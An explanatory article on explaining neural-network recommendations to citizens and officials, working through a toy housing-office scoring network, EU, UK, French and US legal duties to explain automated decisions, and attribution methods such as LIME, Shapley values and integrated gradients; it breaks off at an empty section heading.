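# Explaining neural network recommendations to citizens and public officials

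## What a recommendation is and what an explanation of it has to do

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how to explain to people what an AI system did and why. This is most needed when a public body uses a neural network to help decide whether to grant someone's request, investigate them or offer them treatment. A neural network is a program that works from numbers fitted to past cases, unlike older programs, which follow rules that somebody wrote. In these settings it produces a recommendation, either a score that staff compare with a threshold or a written piece of advice. An official receives the recommendation and is accountable for the decision about the citizen, who has to live with the result.

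A program's recommendations were easier to explain when programs ran on written rules. MYCIN, a research prototype from the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, could list the hand-written rules that had contributed to a diagnosis. A trained network has no such rules to list, and since the 1990s researchers have looked for ways to extract readable explanations from one.

*Interpretable Machine Learning Approaches to Prediction of Chronic Homelessness* (VanBerlo, Ross and colleagues, 2020) describes a public-sector case from London, Ontario. The team trained a neural network on the shelter records of 6,521 people to predict who would be chronically homeless six months later, so that staff could step in early. The inputs included monthly income. The network outputs one number between 0 and 1 for each person, and the threshold for flagging someone is 0.5. In testing, it flagged about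 92% of the cases that ended in chronic homelessness, and about 35% of the cases it flagged were false alarms. The team chose this balance because it judged missing a person to be worse than raising a false alarm.

### From inputs to a score

An imaginary housing office, much simpler than the Canadian one, shows what happens inside. Tenants who owe rent ask the office for a payment plan, and a network scores each request from three features, which is the usual word for measured inputs: a is monthly income in thousands of euros, d is months of arrears, and t is years at the address. The whole network is four lines long:

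h1 = ReLU(a − 0.5d)

h2 = ReLU(d − t)

z = h1 − h2 + 1

score = sigmoid(z)

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and turns z = 0 into 0.5. The office's software recommends approval when the score is 0.5 or above, which means z is at least zero.

For an applicant who earns €2,000 a month, is three months behind and has lived at the address for one year, a = 2, d = 3 and t = 1. The first line gives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the second gives 3 − 1 = 2, so z = 0.5 − 2 + 1 = −0.5. The sigmoid of −0.5 is 0.38, and the recommendation is to refuse. The 0.38 can be read as a 38% chance that the tenant would keep to a plan only if the office has checked that about 38% of past applicants with such scores kept to theirs.

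h1 and h2 are called hidden units because they are neither input nor output, and their values for a given applicant are called activations. The multipliers in front of the features and the hidden units are the weights. In a real network, a training program sets the weights. It starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them a little at a time until the scores fit the recorded outcomes, which here might be whether earlier tenants completed their plans. A deep network has many layers of hidden units, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. Networks that handle text or images have millions to billions of weights.

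### Why the weights are not yet an explanation

The housing network has so few numbers that anyone with patience can follow it, but its weights don't directly show how much a month of arrears counts, because the effect varies between applicants. For the applicant above, both hidden units are positive and the four lines simplify to z = a − 1.5d + t + 1, so each month lowers z by 1.5. For a tenant on the same income who has spent ten years at the address, h2 is zero and each month lowers z by 0.5. For a tenant with a very low income and a short tenancy, h1 is zero and each month lowers z by 1. Two hidden units can be on or off in four combinations, each with its own formula. Given enough inputs, every further unit can double the number of formulas, so a network with 300 units can in principle contain more formulas than there are atoms in the observable universe.

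Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, explain understanding in terms of compression. Engineers have a complete description of a trained network, since they know every weight and can compute any activation, but they cannot say how it distinguishes a cat from a dog because they lack a short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who applies three rules in order will never lose. No such short set of rules is known for the board game Go, and a network that plays it well reflects the game's complexity. Lillicrap and Kording reported that, at the time of writing, networks for labelling photographs could not readily be shrunk below about 100,000 free parameters, and that people could not understand the shrunken versions either.

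According to *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), a satisfying description of a given network may not exist, but it is reasonable to expect some description shorter than the full list of weights and activity values. Research practice has since moved towards more limited goals. The interpretability team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent years trying to fully understand network mechanisms by breaking them into readable components. The team now gives more weight to work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026).

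A tenant or an official can understand one refusal with far less than the whole network. For this applicant and similar ones, a single formula out of the four is exact. Much of the work of explanation is finding such a small account for one case and knowing how different another case can be before the account becomes wrong.

### Who reads the explanation, and what for

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts readers of explanations by what they know and what they want. Developers know the technology but little about the field where it is used, and they want to find and fix faults. Operators, such as doctors and bankers, know the field but little about the technology, and they want help with decisions. Auditors and compliance officers know something about both, and they check for fairness and regulatory compliance. The people affected by decisions know little about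 either, and they want to understand a decision or contest it.

In the housing office, an engineer would look at h2 and wonder why the network subtracts years from months. The official wants to know whether the arrears figure means much for this particular tenant. A court, if the case reaches one, asks whether the office acted lawfully, which depends on duties that vary between legal systems. The tenant wants to know why the office refused and what to do next. Dhar and colleagues give such readers a low rating, which needs qualifying. The tenant may know nothing of housing policy but knows the facts of the case better than anyone in the office, and is the reader most likely to notice a wrong figure.

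An explanation made for one audience may not answer another's questions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes engineers who give decision-makers a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have been transparent. But the decision-makers have causal and regulatory questions that the ranking does not answer, such as why one variable outranks another.

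Readers also differ in what they want to do. Huang and Grote (2026) separate three purposes in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. Justifying the system means defending the use of the model on everyone it will score. The institution has to do this by showing a record of reliable results, fair treatment across groups, and good reasons for choices like the one the Canadian team made between missed cases and false alarms. Recourse means identifying what a person can change to get a different decision next time. Contestation means showing that a decision already made was wrong and should be reversed.

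Officials can also use explanations before a decision is made, to check a recommendation and decide whether to follow it. Fredriksson and Rambjer, in *Prediction versus discretion*, study a statistical profiling tool at the Swedish Public Employment Service that predicts the risk of long-term unemployment and recommends support for the jobseekers at highest risk. Caseworkers make the final assignment, and they face a trade-off between helping the people at greatest risk and helping those who would benefit most from a programme. Because the tool targets risk, even a perfect explanation of why someone's risk is high would not tell a caseworker how much that person would benefit.

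One sentence about the refused tenant shows how much these uses differ: "With a monthly income of €2,500 and everything else the same, the recommendation would have been to approve." This is true, because at a = 2.5 the first hidden unit rises to 1, z becomes 0 and the score is exactly 0.5. Statements of this form are called counterfactual explanations, and this one is adequate for recourse, at least if the tenant can find more hours of work.

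Now suppose that the office booked a payment late and the tenant owes two months, not three. With d = 2, both hidden units equal 1, z is 1, the score is 0.73 and the recommendation would have been approval. The sentence about income gives no hint of the mistake, and a tenant who trusted it might look for a second job. A list of the recorded inputs would have exposed the error. Huang and Grote reach the same conclusion about a mortgage applicant whose debt-to-income ratio the bank has got wrong. They argue that asking applicants to confirm their records is simpler and more reliable than hoping that a counterfactual happens to reveal the error. The sentence about income doesn't justify the system either, because one tenant's case doesn't show how often the scores are wrong. An official checking the recommendation learns that a different income figure could change it, but not whether three months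 of arrears is a good reason to expect a plan to fail.

In *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, Berman examines how far a system at the Swedish employment service lets jobseekers understand the basis of a decision and appeal or take other action. The service launched the system in 2020 to help decide who enters an employment support initiative, and Berman concentrates on the formal letters that explain those decisions. Each letter has to serve more than one of these uses, as is usual when a public body writes to a citizen.

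### Faithful, plausible and intelligible

An explanation can be good or bad in several separate ways. It is faithful if it reflects what determined the model's output. It is plausible if it sounds right to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. It is intelligible if its intended reader can understand it well enough to use it.

The refused tenant might be told that "the rent is too high for your income". This explanation is plausible and intelligible but unfaithful, because rent is not among the network's inputs. The line ReLU(2 − 1.5) − ReLU(3 − 1) + 1 = −0.5 is wholly faithful but unintelligible to most tenants. Another explanation might be, "You are three months behind and have been here one year. The network subtracts the one from the three and deducts the result, two, from your score." This is easy to follow and faithful as far as it goes, but it is absurd, because no housing officer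 would subtract years from months. The absurdity is the most valuable thing about the explanation, because it shows an official that the network needs attention.

Corrêa de Araújo, de Almeida Maia and Pedrini (2025), in *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position*, recall a well-known case of the same kind, in which a model told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background of the photographs. Snow is a poor reason for calling an animal a wolf, but it was the correct explanation of how the model told them apart.

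Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing an explanation's plausibility with its faithfulness. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because nothing prompts the judge to doubt it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical problem, because the person asking wants to understand how the decision was made, and trying to persuade them that it was correct conflicts with that.

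Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Good results in use do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the explanations that highlight content words and make better decisions, but they would learn nothing true about which words the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They would ask how faithful it is, for which model and which inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose.

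An explanation must suit its readers as well as be faithful. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) cites studies in which explanations poorly suited to their readers led people to rely on a system inappropriately, although the evidence behind the explanations was technically correct. Authors also define terms differently. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) uses "plausibility" to mean being both coherent and understandable, two properties that the tenant's case shows to be separate. Sun also adds "utility" for whether an explanation helps people reach their goal.

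### Scoring networks and language models

The housing network and the Canadian one both compute scores from tables. Each feature has a fixed meaning and its own column, the output is one number, and anybody with access can change a single entry and rerun the calculation. Neither network produces words, so any verbal explanation has to come from a person or a separate program.

A language model works differently. The office might give it the tenant's letter, the case file and the housing guidance, and ask for advice. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the advice is complete. The advice may be a page long, with the recommendation and the reasons for it in the same text. There is no column for arrears and usually no threshold.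 Anyone who wants to explain the advice must first decide which part of the output to explain, such as the word "refuse" or the whole page.

Sun compares three forms of explanation for these models. One is highlights, which mark the parts of the input that mattered most to the output. Attribution methods produce them by scoring each part's contribution, and researchers have recently adapted these methods to answers many tokens long. But scores for single tokens can miss relations between them. In Sun's fact-checking example, the name "Rodney" matters because it occurs in both the claim and the evidence, and a score for either occurrence alone does not show the match. Similarly, "three months" in the tenant's letter may matter only because the guidance sets a limit of two months.

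The remaining two forms are text. One is a free-standing written explanation, and the other is a chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. Both are far easier for a citizen to read than a table of token scores, but their weakness is faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a separate component learns from human-supplied examples how to write explanations. This training rewards text that resembles a human reason, but it does not guarantee that the reason played any part in the model's output.

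## Finding out what explanation the law requires

How much an office must explain about a refusal depends on the country, the subject of the decision and how the official used the network's recommendation. Some duties apply only to fully automated decisions, while others apply whenever the network's output played a part. Anyone preparing an explanation has to find out which duties apply before choosing a technique, because they require different content. For example, a short list of main factors can satisfy American credit law without meeting the requirements of European data protection law.

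In the European Union, the starting point is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the person has consented, or a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, which is the usual basis for public bodies. Article 15 lets the person ask whether an organisation makes such decisions and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". The organisation normally has one month to answer.

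The word "solely" and the phrase "meaningful information" were both open to dispute. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, has now ruled on what each means.

### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, calculates a score for the probability that a person will repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency about this information, it told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but it treated the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that lenders made the decisions and that it only supplied them with information.

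The CJEU rejected this argument on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the organisation receiving it "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused loans to consumers with low scores. The CJEU also said that treating only the lender's step as the decision would leave a gap in protection. The agency would not have to give an explanation because it had not taken the decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the agency had produced the score.

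A public body that buys scores from an outside agency can be in the same position as the lender. The court set no figure for how often decisions must follow the score for reliance to count as strong, and left that to national courts. An office whose staff depart from the score in one case out of a hundred looks much like the banks in the SCHUFA case, but it is harder to judge whether reliance is strong if they depart from it in one case out of four.

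### The ten-euro phone contract

An Austrian customer, called CK in the court papers, wanted a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The operator refused, saying that her credit standing was insufficient. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on the blog Recent developments in European Consumer Law. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority. According to the privacy blog datenschutz notizen, the agency had given her general information about how it processed data but had not disclosed exactly where the data came from or how it calculated the score.

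An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR by not providing meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least by not adequately explaining why it couldn't. CK then sought to enforce that decision, and the enforcement court asked the CJEU what Dun & Bradstreet had to do in practice.

The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful, so a plausible account of how credit scoring usually works would not be enough. The explanation must also be intelligible to the customer.

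An explanation must be sufficiently concise and intelligible, which rules out handing over the algorithm or describing every step in detail. It must also relate to the individual case, so general principles are not enough, as datenschutz notizen points out. In the housing example, the network's four lines would be too detailed for the tenant, and "we consider your income and payment history" would be too general.

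The court suggested that it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which the court offered as one suitable method without making it compulsory. The housing office could write to its tenant:

"We used your monthly income (€2,000), the months of rent you owe (three) and your years at this address (one). A higher income or a longer stay would have raised your score, and owing more rent would have lowered it. If you had owed two months' rent, the recommendation would have been to approve."

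The letter is exact for this tenant and needs no formula. It also lists the recorded figures, so the tenant can spot any errors in them. This matters legally because the CJEU linked the right to an explanation with the person's ability to challenge the decision.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy, and an Austrian provision generally excluded access to information when disclosure would endanger a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. An organisation that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian courts and authorities must now disregard the provision, although it has not been repealed.

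A housing office that bought its network from a supplier therefore can't refuse to give an explanation just by citing a confidentiality clause. Before signing the contract, the office would be wise to secure the right to obtain the relevant details and pass them to a regulator or a judge.

Legal scholars had argued since 2016 over whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation, because the phrase "explanation of the decision reached" appears only in its non-binding preamble. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment settled the question for solely automated decisions. Proposals to amend the GDPR were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

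### EU duties that reach assisted decisions

*Article 86* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, even if the system did not act alone. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The quotations are from *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, where the compliance firm Prighter reprints the article.

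The explanation required by Article 86 of the AI Act concerns the decision more than the model. The housing office would have to tell the tenant that a network scored the request at 0.38, below the threshold of 0.5, that an official then reviewed it, and which considerations led to the refusal. Article 86 doesn't expressly require an account of how the network combined its features. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it is mainly useful for assisted decisions that the GDPR right does not cover.

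The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists employment, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services among the high-risk uses. The act's preamble mentions housing assistance as an essential public service, so a system that helps decide on payment plans for tenants could well count as high-risk.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules defining the systems it covers do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 without changing that date, but it postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027 for the uses covered by Article 86. The amending regulation does not resolve whether a citizen can rely on Article 86 in the meantime.

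The postponement also affects whether people know they can ask for an explanation. Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or assist with decisions about them. That duty is postponed too. Until it starts, a tenant may receive a refusal that doesn't mention a neural network, and so have no reason to ask for an explanation of its recommendation.

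The act generally applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new start date only after their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The preamble to the European Union's amending regulation extends this grace period to later copies of the same type and model, provided the design remains unchanged. A public body could therefore install an older product in 2028 and still have until August 2030 to comply. An office that receives a request under Article 86 in the meantime would be prudent to answer it, since describing the system's role and the main reasons for the decision takes little work.

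In November 2024 a Bulgarian court sent the CJEU 17 questions in a dispute between a telecoms company and a customer who had not paid his bills (Inside Global Tech, *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making*, 2025). The customer argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees fell under Article 86 of the AI Act.

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, 2023/2225, has a separate rule for credit, which has applied through national laws since 20 November 2026. When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, Article 18 allows the consumer to ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. According to the directive's preamble, the explanation should also cover the main variables. The consumer can also give their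 own view and ask a person to review both the assessment and the decision. Because Article 18 requires only that the assessment "involves" automated processing, these rights apply even when a person makes the final decision.

This duty requires more for assisted decisions than any other EU duty, but it covers only consumer credit. It excludes agreements to postpone payment of an existing debt free of charge, so it would not cover the tenant's interest-free payment plan.

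France has had a broader rule for public bodies since its Digital Republic Act of 2016. When an authority bases an individual decision on an algorithm, it must state this in the decision, and the person may request the main characteristics of the processing. These include how and how much the algorithm contributed, which data it used and where they came from, and the parameters applied to that person and, where appropriate, their weighting. The rule covers decision support and has exceptions for matters such as national security.

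The wording about weighting fits older scoring formulas better than neural networks. The office could tell the housing applicant that each month of arrears lowered the network's total by 1.5, but this figure would be wrong for a tenant who has lived at the address for ten years. The French Constitutional Council set stricter requirements in 2018. An authority must be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the processing worked in their case. It may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

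### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU and has since changed the part on automated decisions. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that the new Article 22C has required safeguards for significant, solely automated decisions since 5 February 2026. An organisation must tell the person affected about such a decision, let them comment on it and challenge it, and involve a human if they ask.

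These safeguards do not cover a decision with meaningful human involvement, even if an AI system materially influenced it. When judging whether the involvement was meaningful, an organisation must consider how far profiling (the automated evaluation of a person) produced the decision. The UK test resembles the EU's in this respect. British courts may consider the CJEU's SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments but are not bound by them, because both came after Brexit.

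Article 22C requires "information" about the decision but does not specify its content in as much detail as the CJEU did for the European right. For a decision with real human involvement, a citizen has to rely on other law, mainly public law. Huq argues that an authority's ordinary duty to inform itself before deciding extends to the reliability of any AI system it relies on. That duty does not give the citizen a separate right to an explanation of the model.

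### The United States

Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them, whether a person, a model, or both made the decision. The lender must state the principal reasons, and cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet internal standards.

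Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The lender must disclose a factor even if the applicant would be puzzled by how it relates to creditworthiness. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It suggests that the lender can choose them by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for people who narrowly passed or for all applicants. The choice of comparison group can change which factors rank highest.

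The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Under the commentary, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. A lender using the housing network could therefore name only income, arrears and length of residence. The applicant would learn less than from the letter above, which shows whether each figure counted for or against the applicant and gives a change that would have reversed the recommendation.

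The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees this regulation, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 on lenders that use complex models. The bureau said that a lender could not excuse vague reasons by claiming its algorithm was too complicated to understand, and that ticking the nearest item on a sample form was not enough if it did not reflect the real reason. It withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The withdrawal removed the bureau's published interpretation but did not change the statute or the regulation, so lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons.

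Colorado's SB 26-189 extends beyond credit. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace a 2024 AI law that had not yet taken effect. The new law is due to apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, though a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company x.AI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists housing, lending, employment, health care, and essential government services and public benefits among the subjects the law covers.

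The act applies when the technology "materially influences" a decision, and it expressly covers recommendations and scores that assist a human. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the organisation must describe the technology's role in plain language. Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* adds that this notice must give a simple way to request more information about the system and the data, and explain the rights to correct inaccurate data and to ask for meaningful human review. The 2024 law would also have required the principal reasons for the decision.

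The state attorney general is due to issue rules by 1 January 2027 that are meant to clarify what the description must contain. The attorney general also enforces the act, which gives people no new right to sue. Until 2030, an organisation gets 60 days to correct a violation, if it can be corrected, before the attorney general can take action.

### What an official's signature changes

Suppose the housing network recommends refusal and an official signs each refusal letter within seconds. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities treats this as a solely automated decision, because human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the result and considers the relevant data. The tenant then has the full right from the Dun & Bradstreet case. In the UK, such a signature should not count as meaningful involvement either.

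A second official reads the file, telephones the tenant and sometimes rejects the network's advice, but refuses this request largely because of the score of 0.38. This decision generally falls outside both the GDPR right and Article 22C, even though the score may have changed the outcome. The same is true of decisions by caseworkers at the Swedish employment service, who make the final choice after seeing a risk prediction, if their discretion is real.

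The tenant cannot tell from the signature whether an official reviewed the network's recommendation or routinely approved it. The evidence, such as how long officials spend on a file and how often they overrule the network, is in the office's records. An office that describes routine approval as human review can therefore refuse an explanation it owes, and the tenant may have to go to a regulator or a court to prove that the approval was routine.

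Even when the review was real, anyone in the EU or the UK can generally ask an organisation for a copy of their personal data and have errors corrected, because these rights don't depend on the decision being automated. For the tenant whose arrears the office recorded wrongly, that request could be more useful than an explanation of the network.

| Rule and start date | Solely automated or assisted decision | Who may ask | What the organisation must say |
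|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 15 (2018) | Solely automated, including a score on which the decision draws strongly | The person whose data it used | Which data it used and how, under the procedure and principles actually applied |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 (2 August 2026; effect uncertain before 2 December 2027) | Both | A person significantly and adversely affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
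| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 (20 November 2026) | Both | A consumer seeking credit | The logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision |
| French Digital Republic Act (2016) | Both | The person the public decision concerns | The algorithm's contribution, data, parameters and operations |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C (5 February 2026) | Solely automated | The person the decision concerns | Information about the decision |
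| US Regulation B (in force) | Both, and purely human decisions | A refused credit applicant | The specific principal reasons |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (due 1 January 2027) | Both, if the technology materially influenced the decision | An adversely affected consumer, who receives the notice without asking | The technology's role, and how to obtain data, correction and human review |

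## Measuring which inputs drove the recommendation

An American lender has to name the principal reasons for a refusal, and a French authority may have to state how much weight each parameter had. Both need a number for how much each feature contributed to the output in one person's case. Researchers call this number an attribution. Dozens of methods produce attributions, and four of them show the main ideas: the gradient, LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients. All four work on a trained model without changing it. Each measures something slightly different, so they can give the same feature different numbers for one applicant, sometimes with opposite signs.

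The housing network is small enough to work through all four by hand. For the refused tenant, income a is 2, arrears d are 3, years at the address t are 1, and z is −0.5. The calculations below attribute z rather than the score of 0.38 because the sigmoid flattens out towards 0 and 1, so the same change in z can move the score a lot for one applicant and hardly at all for another.

### Four calculations for one tenant

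The gradient lists the slope of the output z for each feature. The slope for income, written ∂z/∂a, measures how fast z changes when income changes very slightly and the other features stay fixed. Training programs already compute slopes to adjust the weights, so anyone who has the network can find the gradient with little computation. For this tenant the network reduces to z = a − 1.5d + t + 1, so the gradient is (1, −1.5, 1).

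These numbers depend on the units. If the office recorded income in euros instead of thousands of euros, the slope for income would drop from 1 to 0.001, even though nothing about the tenant or the network had changed. A gradient can also be zero for a feature that matters. For a tenant with the same income and arrears but ten years at the address, h2 is off and the slope for years is zero. Yet if that tenant had spent only one year at the address, z would be lower by 2. Sarpong and Commey's survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), calls this problem saturation.

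LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs only the model's outputs. It creates artificial applicants by adding random noise to the tenant's features, runs each of them through the network, and fits a linear formula g to the results, giving more weight to the artificial applicants who are most like the tenant. The weights in g are the attributions. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, write the task as choosing g to minimise

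Σ π(x′) [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g), with π(x′) = exp(−D(x, x′)²/σ²)

Here f is the network, x the tenant, x′ an artificial applicant and D the distance between x and x′. The width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and Ω is a penalty for using many features, which keeps the explanation short.

If all the samples stay where both hidden units are positive, and there is no penalty, LIME gives (1, −1.5, 1), the same as the gradient. With wider samples, using noise with standard deviations of €1,000, one month and one year, and a σ so large that distance hardly matters, LIME gives about (0.67, −1.26, 0.92), because h1 is off in about a third of the samples. About one in six of these artificial applicants has lived at the address for a negative number of years, but the network still returns an output for them.

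Shapley values need a baseline, a reference input to measure against. Suppose the office chooses a typical applicant with €3,000 a month, no arrears and five years at the address. That applicant's z is 4, so the attributions must add up to a fall of 4.5. The calculation starts from the typical applicant, swaps in the tenant's values one at a time, and records each change in z. The size of each change can depend on the order. Swapping in three months of arrears lowers z by 1.5 if the time at the address is still five years, because h2 stays off, but by 3.5 if the tenant's one year has already been swapped in. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in z from swapping it in, taken over all possible orders.

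| Order of swapping in | Income | Arrears | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, arrears, years | −1 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Income, years, arrears | −1 | −3.5 | 0 |
| Arrears, income, years | −1 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Arrears, years, income | −1 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Years, income, arrears | −1 | −3.5 | 0 |
| Years, arrears, income | −1 | −3.5 | 0 |
| Average | −1 | −2.5 | −1 |

The general formula for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

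M is the number of features, S is a set of features already swapped in, and v(S) is the output at that stage. The sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the idea in 1953 as a way to divide a joint gain among the players in a game.

As Chauhan and colleagues explain, Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: they add up to the model's output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature whose effect grows never gets a smaller share. Computing them exactly takes a long time because even twenty features form more than a million sets. The popular software SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) therefore usually estimates the values from a sample, and it often averages over many baselines drawn from past records.

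*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which move all the features together, in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the applicant x, and accumulate the gradient on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂z/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

At a fraction α of the way from the typical applicant to the tenant, income is a = 3 − α, months of arrears are d = 3α, and years at the address are t = 5 − 4α. The first hidden unit is on throughout. The second turns on at α = 5/7, after which months of arrears exceed years at the address. The slope for income is always 1, and multiplying it by the difference of −1 gives an attribution of −1. The slope for arrears is −0.5 at first and −1.5 over the last two sevenths of the path, an average of about −0.79, and multiplying by the difference of three months gives −2.36. The slope for years at the address is 0 at first and 1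 over the last two sevenths, an average of 2/7, and multiplying by the difference of −4 years gives about −1.14.

These attributions, like the Shapley values, add up to −4.5, the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline's. This property is called completeness, and the gradient doesn't have it.

### "Your income counted against you"

Software often uses zero for every feature as the baseline. For the housing network, that baseline is a tenant with no income, no arrears and no time at the address, which gives z = 1. The third baseline in the table below is a tenant the network only just approves, with an income of €1,500 a month, two months of arrears and half a year at the address. These values give z = 0.

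| Baseline and method | Income | Arrears | Years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical applicant, Shapley | −1 | −2.5 | −1 | −4.5 |
| Typical applicant, integrated gradients | −1 | −2.36 | −1.14 | −4.5 |
| All zeros, Shapley | +1.25 | −3.25 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| All zeros, integrated gradients | +2 | −4.5 | +1 | −1.5 |
| Narrowly approved tenant, both methods | +0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Income lowers the tenant's total in the first two rows and raises it in the other three. All five rows are correct, because earning €1,000 less than the typical applicant lowers the total, while earning €2,000 rather than nothing raises it. Telling the tenant only that "your income counted against you" leaves out what the income was compared with. A complete explanation would be "Your income is €1,000 a month below our typical applicant's, and this lowered your total by 1."

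The sign also doesn't show how a change in income would affect z. More income raises z for this tenant whatever the baseline, so someone who took "counted against you" to mean that a lower income would have helped would be wrong.

Income has a positive attribution even when the baseline is the narrowly approved tenant, who is an ordinary person, so the result can't be blamed on the all-zero baseline, which resembles no likely applicant. Comparison with the narrowly approved tenant gives arrears as the only reason for the refusal, while comparison with the typical applicant gives three reasons. The commentary on Regulation B allows an American lender to use either kind of comparison, and in a case like this one the choice would determine whether the refusal letter mentions income.

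The office must also decide what it means for a feature to be absent. The calculations above replace an absent feature with the baseline's value, whatever the other features are. In real records, features such as age, length of tenancy and savings are correlated, so this creates applicants with unlikely combinations of values. The alternative is to average the output over real applicants who share the values already swapped in. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two approaches are sure to agree only if the features are independent.

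Averaging over similar applicants can give a large attribution to a feature the model never uses if that feature is correlated with one the model does use. For a tenant who wants to know what determined the output, simple replacement is more faithful. Sarpong and Commey recommend it as the default for data in tables, with a discussion of the alternative when features are closely linked.

### Heat maps for images and text

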